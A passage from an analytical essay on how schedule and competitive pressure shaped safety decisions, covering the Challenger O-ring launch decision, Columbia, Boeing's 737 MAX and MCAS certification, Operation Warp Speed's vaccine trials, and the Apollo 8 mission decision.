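By early 1986, the flight rate was straining the programme. Many contract workers at the launch site worked at least 72 hours a week, and fatigue contributed to a serious fuelling incident on 6 January. Challenger needed roughly 300 parts, and technicians took 45 of them from other shuttles. The flight rate also left less time to learn from each flight. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters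 and found new damage to the seals.

This schedule pressure had built up over years. The Rogers Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pushed for a launch on 28 January, and it rejected a rumour that the White House wanted the crew to appear in the State of the Union address. Waiting a day would not have let a rival win anything. Competition could have affected the decision only indirectly, through the flight rate NASA had promised.

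### How the joint worked

Two boosters, made by the company Morton Thiokol, helped lift the shuttle. Each was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Where two cases met, the rim of the upper one fitted into a groove in the lower one. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, ran around the joint to keep hot gas in.

When the booster ignited, gas pressure pushed the first ring into the gap it had to seal. The same pressure bent the joint and widened the gap, so the ring had to move quickly. The second ring, a backup, could lose contact as the joint bent. In August 1985, Thiokol told NASA that the second ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to seal over the next 160, and had only a slight chance of sealing after that.

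Rubber stiffens in the cold and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. The Rogers Commission concluded that the seals in the lowest joint of Challenger's right booster failed and let hot gas through.

### The evening of 27 January

The Rogers Commission reconstructed the evening from testimony and documents. The times below are Florida time.

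NASA called off the launch at 12:36 p.m. because of high winds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. At about one o'clock, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the cold. An hour later, senior officials discussed what a night in the low twenties Fahrenheit might do to the launch pad's drains and fire-suppression system, but nobody mentioned the O-rings.

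Thiokol's engineers met in Utah at about 2:30. The forecast alarmed them because it was far below any temperature at which the shuttle had flown. Allan McDonald, who represented Thiokol's booster project at the launch site, obtained a more detailed forecast, with a low of 22°F at around 6 a.m. and 26°F at launch time. He asked the engineers to prepare charts and recommend a safe launch temperature. He also insisted that engineers, not programme managers, make the decision.

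At 5:45, in a first conference call, Thiokol suggested waiting until at least noon. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, understood this as a recommendation to delay. He suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and decided not to involve Aldrich.

The main call began at 8:45, half an hour late, with 34 people listed as participants. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recalled that his staff were still making charts while they sent others to NASA. Some charts were handwritten, and not all had arrived when the discussion began. Boisjoly reused one chart unchanged from an earlier presentation in Washington.

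Boisjoly's main evidence came from a flight in January 1985, when the joints had been at 53°F, the coldest yet. Hot gas had blown past the first O-ring and left black soot. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also left soot. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left much more, but when NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he couldn't. He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how the rubber recovered its shape. Lund recommended not launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

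Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, disagreed. The launch rules set no minimum temperature for the joint, and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said that with a limit of 53°F, the shuttle might not fly until April. He later said that only people in the room with him seemed to have heard this, so the remark may be better evidence of his own concerns than of what changed Thiokol's mind. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

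At about 10:30, Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted thirty. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

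Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. They reasoned that the first ring could lose three times as much rubber as it had on the worst earlier flight and still seal. They also reasoned that the second ring would hold if the first failed, although NASA had officially stopped treating it as a reliable backup in 1982.

When the call resumed at 11, Thiokol's booster programme manager, Joe Kilminster, said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke, although Boisjoly and Thompson had not changed their minds. Boisjoly later said that he had made his case and that managers had the right to decide. The experiments on groups under time pressure suggest that silence at the end of a long meeting is poor evidence of agreement.

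Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30. They warned him that rough seas might stop ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the argument over the O-rings. Mulloy thought the argument was a matter for his own level of management and that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it. After the accident, Rogers asked the launch director, the head of the launch site, NASA's head of space flight and Aldrich whether they had known of Thiokol's objections, and all four said no.

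### Who had to prove what

NASA normally required contractors to show that their equipment was ready. Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that on this evening its staff found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work. He said he did not notice the change until days later.

Thiokol had certified the boosters in writing on 9 January, and NASA had completed its review on the 15th, so by the 27th the launch would go ahead unless somebody stopped it. The engineers were asking managers to withdraw an approval they had already given. Under the normal rule, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait. Nobody had announced a new rule, but Kilminster presented the same data with a recommendation to launch.

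The new burden of proof was also impossible to meet. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could not have proved the seals would fail, because earlier ones had held. Even with a one in four chance of disaster, the most likely result would still have been a safe flight.

Much the same thing happened the next morning with Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter. Workers had left water running to keep the pipes from freezing, and ice covered the launch tower. Rockwell had about an hour to work out whether flying ice might damage the orbiter. Rocco Petrone, the head of its space transportation division, told his staff to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. One of his vice presidents recalled telling the 9 a.m. meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich recalled that Rockwell mentioned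 a small extra risk but did not ask NASA to stop the launch.

The commission agreed that Rockwell's position was ambiguous and found that the ice did not cause the accident. However, it thought NASA appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe. The two disputes concerned different companies and different parts of the vehicle, so Mulloy's manner on the telephone can't fully explain the change.

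### The flights left out of the comparison

When the managers discussed temperature, they compared only the flights on which heat or gas had affected the O-rings. There were seven, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. Four were at 63°F or below and three at 66°F or above, which looks like no pattern at all. The Rogers Commission then added the flights with no damage:

| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share damaged |
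|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

The managers considered only the first column of numbers, which can't show whether cold matters because it doesn't include how often the shuttle flew in the cold without damage. If temperature made no difference and damage occurred at random on seven of the 24 flights, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among them is about one in 300. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the cutoff for the coldest flights was chosen after looking at the results. The pattern is similar for air temperature, with damage on four of 21 launches at 61°F or above and on every colder one, according to extracts from the commission's findings in the Los Angeles Times (1986).

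Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used the flight record to estimate what NASA could have known before the launch. At 31°F, they put the chance of a catastrophic failure of these joints at 13 percent or more. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have lowered it to about 2 percent. (The 31°F refers to the joint. The air was at 36°F.)

The 13 percent figure is uncertain, because 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight and none of the damaged seals had led to a disaster. Mulloy also had some evidence that the seals would work in the cold, from two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. But the launch decision didn't require a precise figure, because the complete record was a clear warning about cold and a short delay would have avoided most of the estimated risk. Launching was therefore a bad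 decision, and would have been even if Challenger had landed safely.

The rush on the evening before the launch explains only part of the mistake. Anyone with the flight records could have compared O-ring damage with launch temperature in an hour, and Thiokol had suspected a link between the two since January 1985. The commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had carefully analyzed the full flight history of the O-rings.

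### One bad night or years of acceptance

The engineers who designed the joint had expected that hot gas would never touch the rings. The Rogers Commission traced how that standard gave way:

| Date | What happened | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring | They left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| March 1984 | An analysis put the worst possible damage at 0.090 inches, and a ring with a cut of 0.095 inches sealed in a test | They accepted some damage as a risk of flying |
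| January 1985 | The coldest flight had severe gas leakage | Thiokol said cold made leakage more likely, but called it acceptable |
| April 1985 | A ring in a different joint lost 0.171 inches, against a predicted maximum of 0.070 | Marshall put a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| August 1985 | Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the damage so far | They advised NASA to keep flying while engineers worked on a repair |

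Feynman called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to worry less about the next flight.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan built her explanation on this history in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She gave the name normalization of deviance to the process by which a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own standard. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, she traced this process to a culture of production pressure, businesslike efficiency, obedience to hierarchy and rule-following. In her account, years of earlier decisions had made the risk look ordinary, and the managers followed their procedures without knowingly gambling with lives to meet a launch date.

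According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the commission concluded that managers knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous, and that they failed to warn their superiors or act promptly. The commission also found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

The House Committee on Science and Technology came closer to Vaughan's view in that it considered several years of poor technical decisions, more than poor communication, to be the underlying problem. Information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management, yet nobody proposed grounding the fleet. However, the August 1985 briefing combined the warning with advice that flying was safe, so the response to it doesn't show what senior officials would have done if they had heard engineers argue against a launch.

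The best evidence for Vaughan's explanation is that the reviews in 1984 and 1985 accepted the damage to the joint, even though they had no deadline of a few hours. If the hurry on 27 January was the main cause of the launch decision, NASA should have judged the joint better in those earlier reviews. Hardy's testimony also fits Vaughan's explanation, since he said the teleconference was much like earlier discussions of flight readiness.

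But Thiokol's engineers objected as soon as the forecast fell outside the range of past experience, even though they had lived with damaged O-rings for years. Boisjoly said he was comfortable flying within that range. If people had simply stopped seeing the danger, the engineers should have accepted the cold too. Lund and Kilminster supported them until NASA pushed back, then changed their advice within about half an hour without any new flight data. Lund also contradicted Hardy, saying that he had never had such a response from Marshall before. Both men were testifying after seven deaths, with their reputations at stake, so the documents from before the launch deserve more weight than their memories.

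Years of acceptance seem to explain why NASA was still flying a joint it knew to be faulty, and the pressure that evening why it flew the joint at 31°F. If Thiokol had kept to its first recommendation, Challenger would probably have survived that week, but the programme would still have been unsafe because the shuttle would have kept flying with the same joint until engineers replaced it. At a risk of 2 percent per flight, 24 flights a year would carry a 38 percent chance of at least one disaster. The true figure was probably lower, since most flights were warmer than 60°F.

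### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch, and hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes how NASA came to treat the strikes as normal, as it had with the O-rings.

During Columbia's last flight, unlike before the Challenger launch, managers had about two weeks. Engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle's wing in orbit, but managers dropped the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when the normal rule would have required proof that it was safe. The burden of proof can evidently reverse even when nobody has to decide overnight.

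NASA had committed itself to launching a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and some managers had a screensaver that counted down to that date. The board concluded that the deadline influenced many decisions in the months before Columbia's launch, but said only that it may have subtly influenced how managers handled the foam strikes. Admitting that the foam was a serious problem could have delayed the next flight and then the station.

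The Columbia accident supports Vaughan's explanation, because the same pattern appeared without a rushed decision the night before launch. But it is not a fully independent test, since Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents. It also provides no evidence about rivalry, because no competitor was trying to finish a space station first. The 2004 deadline came from NASA's need to show the White House and Congress that it could keep a promise after years of cost overruns.

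## The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike NASA, Boeing had a competitor. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people aboard. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews, traces the causes to 2011, when Boeing decided what kind of aircraft to build.

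### How Airbus changed Boeing's plans

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. Boeing didn't hurry to respond. On 14 January 2011, James Albaugh, the head of its airliner division, told employees he didn't think Boeing would put new engines on the 737. He thought the right answer was probably a new small aircraft, which might come out towards the end of the decade.

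That spring, the head of American Airlines telephoned Boeing's chief executive, according to New York Times reporting that the committee cites. American, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, was about to order hundreds from Airbus. On 20 July, American announced an order for 260 Airbus jets, including 130 A320neos. It also pledged to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had not yet launched. Boeing launched them on 30 August as the 737 MAX, with commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines.

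Airbus probably set Boeing's deadline. An industry analyst estimated at the time that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. That saving would have appealed to Boeing even without competition from Airbus, but it was already available in January, when Albaugh preferred a new aircraft. By August, Boeing risked losing one of its most loyal customers if it made airlines wait for a new aircraft.

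Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in January 2012, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, certified it in March 2017. Airbus had just put new engines on an old aircraft, so Boeing's choice to do the same wasn't reckless in itself, but it restricted what the company's engineers could do during those five years.

### From the engines to the software

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits close to the ground. To fit the MAX's larger engines, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings, and lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches. The new engine position made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which can lead to a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift.

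Boeing dealt with the problem with software. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. In December 2011, it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

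This objective gave Boeing a reason to reject or play down anything that pilots would have to learn. In June 2012, the company considered installing a modern crew-alerting system, which lists faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Such systems had been common in newly designed airliners since 1982, and the rules then required a system of that standard. According to an internal presentation, complying would mean "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and would significantly affect training. Boeing asked for an exception, arguing that compliance was impractical, and the FAA granted it. Some experts think the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

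In 2013, a Boeing engineer asked for a computer-calculated airspeed that pilots could compare with the measured one, as on Boeing's 787. Managers refused because of the cost and the risk to the training objective.

In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes of their meeting, if they presented it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". In July 2014, Boeing announced that pilots of the previous model would not need a simulator course, although the FAA was still questioning that assumption. Two years later, the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based lessons, which it expected to take about two hours, though Boeing had planned for up to 16.

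### Ten seconds

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation. He called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond to this condition within four seconds.

Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the company gave it to the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing told the committee that the rules did not require it to share the documents.

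The test took place more than four years before the FAA certified the MAX, so lack of time can't explain why Boeing never acted on the result. Boeing could have trained pilots for the failure or made the failure less likely. Training would have meant explaining MCAS to pilots and possibly putting them in simulators, which Boeing had strong financial reasons to avoid.

### One sensor

MCAS activated based on readings from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down to prevent a stall even when the aircraft wasn't stalling.

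At least three people at Boeing questioned this design or its effects:

| Date | Concern | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | An employee who acted for the FAA asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| June 2016 | After a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, an employee who acted for the FAA raised the danger of faulty readings | Colleagues, especially test pilots, discounted it |
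| June 2016 | An engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue | A colleague thought not, but said a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer far out of position |

Boeing had made MCAS more powerful between the first concern and the other two. On 30 March 2016, Teal and his superior, Keith Leverkuhn, approved a change that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speeds. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Within hours of the approval, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the more powerful version until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

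Teal said that when he approved the change, he didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He didn't know about the 10-second test either. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. An objection could therefore reach several people at Boeing without reaching the person who approved the design.

A warning light was supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the light didn't work on most of the fleet. It planned to fix the light when it introduced a later model in 2020, and didn't tell its customers about the problem until after the first crash.

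The day before that crash, a mechanic in Bali fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. During the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to switch off power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain didn't mention this step in the report. The following morning, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before a different crew lost control. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS activated four times.

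Poor maintenance and an incomplete report contributed to the first crash. But Boeing's safety analysis should have covered sensor failures, and the company later redesigned MCAS so that it uses both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly.

Boeing's savings look small beside the cost of the crashes, which by January 2020 it estimated at nearly $19 billion. Paying Southwest $400 million would have been worthwhile if it had reduced the chance of such a loss by slightly more than two percentage points. This calculation leaves out other airlines, which might have demanded discounts or bought from Airbus, and nobody in 2012 could have known how large the loss would be. But Boeing's own pilot had called a test result catastrophic, which was a good reason to estimate the danger again.

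### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has to approve every new airliner, but it can delegate much of the work. Under delegated certification, Boeing employees known as authorized representatives check the company's designs against the rules on the FAA's behalf. The FAA has relied on some form of delegation for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same, because manufacturers know their own products best. The programme was meant to let the FAA hand over well-understood or low-risk work and concentrate on designs that were new or critical to safety.

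In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. MCAS received less scrutiny than it should have because neither Boeing nor the FAA had classified it as critical to safety. A review by international regulators in 2019 found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, for about 1,500 authorized representatives.

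Unlike drug reviewers facing a deadline, who work for the regulator, Boeing's representatives worked for the company whose sales were at stake. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Two of the concerns about MCAS came from the representatives, and at least four of them knew about the 10-second test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA about the test, and the representative who objected in June 2016 did so only inside Boeing. Some of this silence broke no rule, because the FAA didn't require representatives to pass on everything they learned. This was part of the reason the outside check was weak.

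FAA managers weakened the check further by sometimes overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including in a dispute about the MAX's rudder cables. In February 2017, a month before certification, unions representing FAA staff warned against plans to rely more on audits after approval. They argued that many aircraft could already be carrying passengers by the time an audit found an unsafe design.

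Delegating certification work to manufacturers has a better record than these failures suggest. U.S. airlines flew more than ten million flights a year between 2010 and 2018, with one passenger death in the whole period. But delegation had also caused problems with the 787, which was a new design rather than a re-engined aircraft. Regulators grounded it in January 2013 after its batteries caught fire, and accident investigators later found that the FAA and Boeing's representatives had both missed critical faults. Competition with the A320neo therefore did not create the weakness in delegation, although it may have made delegation more dangerous in the MAX's case.

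### Flying on after the first crash

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had to decide whether the MAX should keep flying while Boeing changed the software. No rival was about to act first, and they could have grounded the fleet and lifted the grounding later.

Boeing and the FAA both sent advice to pilots within days, but neither mentioned MCAS by name. The FAA had named the system in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described the system in a message to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

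In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a change to MCAS, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the MAX keep flying and repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify a grounding, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop, as had happened with Challenger.

The estimate covers decades of flying by thousands of aircraft, so it implied only a small chance of another crash within months. Suppose 3,600 aircraft, roughly the number on order at certification, each fly for 30 years. Fifteen crashes would then be one for every 7,200 aircraft-years of service. If about 300 aircraft were in service during the 132 days between the crashes, the chance of another crash in that time was about 1.5 percent.

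The aircraft's actual record was much worse. When Lion Air flight 610 crashed, the MAX had been in service for 17 months and Boeing had delivered roughly 250. Assuming steady deliveries, the fleet had accumulated about 180 aircraft-years of service. At a rate of one crash per 180 aircraft-years, the chance of another within 132 days was about 45 percent.

| Basis for the estimate | Chance of another crash in 132 days |
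|---|---|
| The FAA's 15 crashes over the life of the fleet | 1.5% |
| One crash in the MAX's first 17 months | 45% |

One crash is weak evidence, and pilots now had some advice to follow, so the higher figure is probably too pessimistic. But if the lower figure had been right, the chance of a crash as early as Lion Air's would have been about 2.5 percent. The FAA therefore had good reason to suspect that it had underestimated the danger. The gap between the two figures was also a reason to ground the fleet until the agency knew more.

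In January 2019, Boeing argued that pilots needed only printed material about MCAS. The FAA warned on 1 March that this might not be enough. Nine days later, the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and on 13 March the FAA grounded the MAX, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. That December, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that he wasn't familiar with the details of the estimate.

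### Pressure of time and pressure of cost

The committee concluded that "costs, schedule, and production pressures" had undermined the MAX's safety. This phrase groups together pressures that could work in different ways. A shortage of time can prevent people from finding or discussing a fault, while a cost target can lead them to ignore one they have already found.

The reasons on record at Boeing mostly concern cost and training:

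| Decision | Reason on record |
|---|---|
| Leave out the modern crew-alerting system | Cost, schedule and training |
| Cut 2,000 hours from avionics testing in 2012 | Cost |
| Refuse the calculated airspeed | Cost and training |
| Present MCAS as part of an older system | Cost, certification and training |

Only the first mentions the schedule, though more certification work would have taken time as well as money. In its findings on the March 2016 MCAS change, the committee doesn't link the missing failure analysis to a deadline. A shortage of time seems most plausible in that case, since certification was a year away.

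Competition from Airbus could still have contributed to the cost-driven decisions, because airlines were choosing between two aircraft and cheaper training made the MAX easier to sell. If so, competition damaged the company's decisions mainly by making some conclusions expensive for Boeing, and another six months might not have helped the engineers. Time pressure had its clearest effect at the start, when Boeing gave up on a new aircraft that airlines would have had to wait for.

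The report is the work of the committee's Democratic majority, as Shepardson (2020) noted in *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*, and majority staff wrote it. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, blamed pressure to compete with Airbus and to "deliver profits for Wall Street".

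Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max*, the Democratic congressman Rick Larsen said this signalled to employees that production dates mattered more than safety. Leverkuhn, however, called the clock an "excitement generator". He said it counted down to switching on the first aircraft and to its first flight, and that staff had to be thorough as well as prompt. Many programmes that ended well probably had similar clocks.

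Boeing and the FAA have both maintained that the certification complied with the rules. An FAA draft review in February 2019 also found no violations, although it noted that Boeing had made assumptions and the FAA had accepted them. Boeing and the FAA may be right, but compliance does not settle whether the decisions were good, since a company can meet every rule and still ignore its own test results. The emails and test records from before the crashes are therefore better evidence than the committee's judgement of them.

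The evidence of time pressure is stronger in Boeing's factories. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the plant that assembled the MAX, warned the head of the 737 programme that pressure to meet the schedule was harming quality. He later testified that he had suggested pausing production, as the military would, and that the programme head had replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organization. Boeing kept increasing production. Boeing had settled the design of MCAS long before, so this pressure in the factories doesn't explain it.

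Since 2024, officials have also faulted Boeing's manufacturing. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. It alleged that, to deliver a MAX on schedule, a Boeing employee had pressed one of the company's authorized representatives to approve it even though the representative thought it did not meet the standards.

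## Fast programmes that kept their safety checks

The Challenger and 737 MAX inquiries took place because people had died. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 large engineering programmes are under heavy schedule pressure, and that one in 200 ends in disaster whether or not it is under pressure. Investigators would look into five disasters and find heavy pressure in about four. They might well blame the pressure, although it had made no difference. To find out whether it matters, they would also have to count the programmes that were under the same pressure and ended well. Thiokol's managers made a similar mistake when they compared only the flights with damaged O-rings.

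Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows that a seal failed can search the files for every memo about seals. Before the failure, the engineers saw those memos among many others about parts that never failed.

Fast programmes that went well can partly correct for this. The US Covid-19 vaccine programme of 2020 and Apollo 8, the first crewed flight to the Moon, are both well documented. Soyuz 1, which the Soviet Union launched during the same space race, killed its pilot.

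### Overlapping the work

In May 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments. The goal was 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Most of the urgency came from the disease, which had killed about 449,000 Americans by early February 2021, roughly 36,000 a month since the first US cases. The vaccine companies were also competing with one another, and President Trump often suggested that a vaccine would arrive before the election on 3 November.

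Companies normally test a vaccine on animals, then on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, and finally on thousands. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the six companies in the programme changed this:

| Usual practice | What companies did in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Complete certain animal studies before testing people | At least half ran some of these studies alongside human trials, or relied on studies of similar vaccines |
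| Review each phase for months before starting the next | They overlapped the phases, and one company cut a six-month review to three weeks |
| Start large-scale manufacturing after the trials | Five of the six started by January 2021, while trials continued |
| Find the lowest dose that works | One company chose a dose that was likely to work and left this question for later |

The companies postponed or shortened some of the usual work, but all six still collected safety and antibody results from a small group before giving the vaccine to thousands of people. They also had earlier experience with the technology. One already had more than ten animal safety studies of vaccines built the same way.

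The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and took on the financial risk of some early manufacturing. If a vaccine failed its trial, the government would lose the money, but nobody outside the trial would have received it. If a billion dollars' worth of doses has a 40 percent chance of being useless, making them early wastes $400 million on average. If it also brings the vaccine forward by three months, each month saved costs about $133 million, which is cheap in a pandemic that kills tens of thousands of people a month.

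### The two-month rule

The companies did not shrink their final trials to save time. In September 2020, Pfizer raised its planned enrolment from 30,000 people to 44,000, according to Roll Call.

On 6 October, the FDA published its conditions for emergency authorization, a temporary permission that requires less evidence than a full licence. It wanted at least half the participants to have at least two months of follow-up after their last dose. Pharmaceutical Executive (2020) reported that the FDA also asked for safety data on more than 3,000 people who had received the vaccine. A full licence usually requires six months of follow-up for every participant, but GAO notes that most side effects appear within about six weeks.

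The rule made a vaccine before the election very unlikely. Pfizer began its final trial in late July and had enrolled about 30,000 people by the third week of September. If they joined at a steady rate, the middle participant would have joined in late August, had a second dose in mid-September and reached two months after that dose in mid-November.

According to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020), the White House had reportedly blocked the guidance. The FDA put some of its advice in briefing papers for a meeting of its outside advisers, then issued the guidance hours later. After that, anyone who wanted a lower standard would have had to argue for it in public.

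Pharmaceutical Executive reported that the drug industry backed clear standards. Johnson & Johnson already seemed to be planning for two months of follow-up, but it was unclear whether Pfizer's forecast of results in late October allowed for one month or two. The companies had a commercial reason to accept the rule, because a company gains little from a vaccine that people refuse, and FDA slides (2020) list the speed of development as one reason people were reluctant to be vaccinated. The rule also applied to every company, so none could beat a rival by watching its volunteers for less time.

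Two months was a compromise. RAPS reported that the consumer representative at the advisers' meeting asked, "Isn't two months a little short?" and pointed out that the World Health Organization recommended three. The FDA also wasn't fully independent, because it is part of the health department that helped run Warp Speed.

In December, the FDA authorized the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which were both about 95 percent effective in their trials. But manufacturing fell behind. By the end of January, the two companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had agreed to supply by the end of March.

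The trials could still miss rare harms. American health officials later counted 11.1 severe allergic reactions per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine. At that rate, if half of the 44,000 participants received two doses each, the trial had a 39 percent chance of including at least one such reaction. The real chance was probably lower, because the trial excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. Most of these reactions began within 15 minutes of the injection, so following participants for longer would not have helped detect them, though a larger trial might have.

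Authorizing the vaccines was a good decision on the evidence available. But both vaccines passed, so nobody knows whether the FDA would have kept to its rule if a promising vaccine had had problems in the seventh week.

### Apollo 8

In June 1968, the first lunar module meant to carry a crew reached Florida with more than 100 deficiencies, according to American Spacecraft's *Tastes of Triumph*, a chapter of NASA's history of Apollo. In August, George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme in Houston, proposed flying to the Moon in December without the lunar module. No crew had yet flown in an Apollo spacecraft or on the Saturn V, the rocket that would launch the mission.

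Many accounts say NASA changed Apollo 8's mission because it expected a Soviet flight around the Moon. Frank Borman, who commanded Apollo 8, recalled his boss telling him that the CIA had learned of Soviet plans to make such a flight by the end of the year. A CIA official also credited the agency's intelligence for the change. But The Space Review's *Artemis 2, Apollo 8, and the problem with history* points out that neither NASA's official records nor Low's diary mentions Soviet plans as a reason. In April, the CIA had considered 1969 more likely than 1968 for a crewed Soviet flight. The records show concern about the late lunar module and the goal of landing on the Moon by the end of the decade. Competition with the Soviet Union was behind that goal and so influenced the date, but fear of one particular flight probably did not.

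NASA made the decision in stages. On 14 August, Low's group presented the plan to Thomas Paine, the agency's deputy head. Paine reminded them that they had recently been unsure whether the next Saturn V was safe enough to carry people. He asked for comments, and all twelve managers on record supported the flight. James Webb, NASA's head, was shocked and inclined to refuse. After asking for more information, he allowed preparations but withheld approval for a lunar flight until Apollo 7 had tested the spacecraft in Earth orbit.

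According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, Apollo 7 flew for nearly 11 days in October, and its main engine fired eight times without failure. Review boards then examined the rocket, spacecraft, launch site and control network. Paine, by then NASA's acting head, approved the lunar flight in November.

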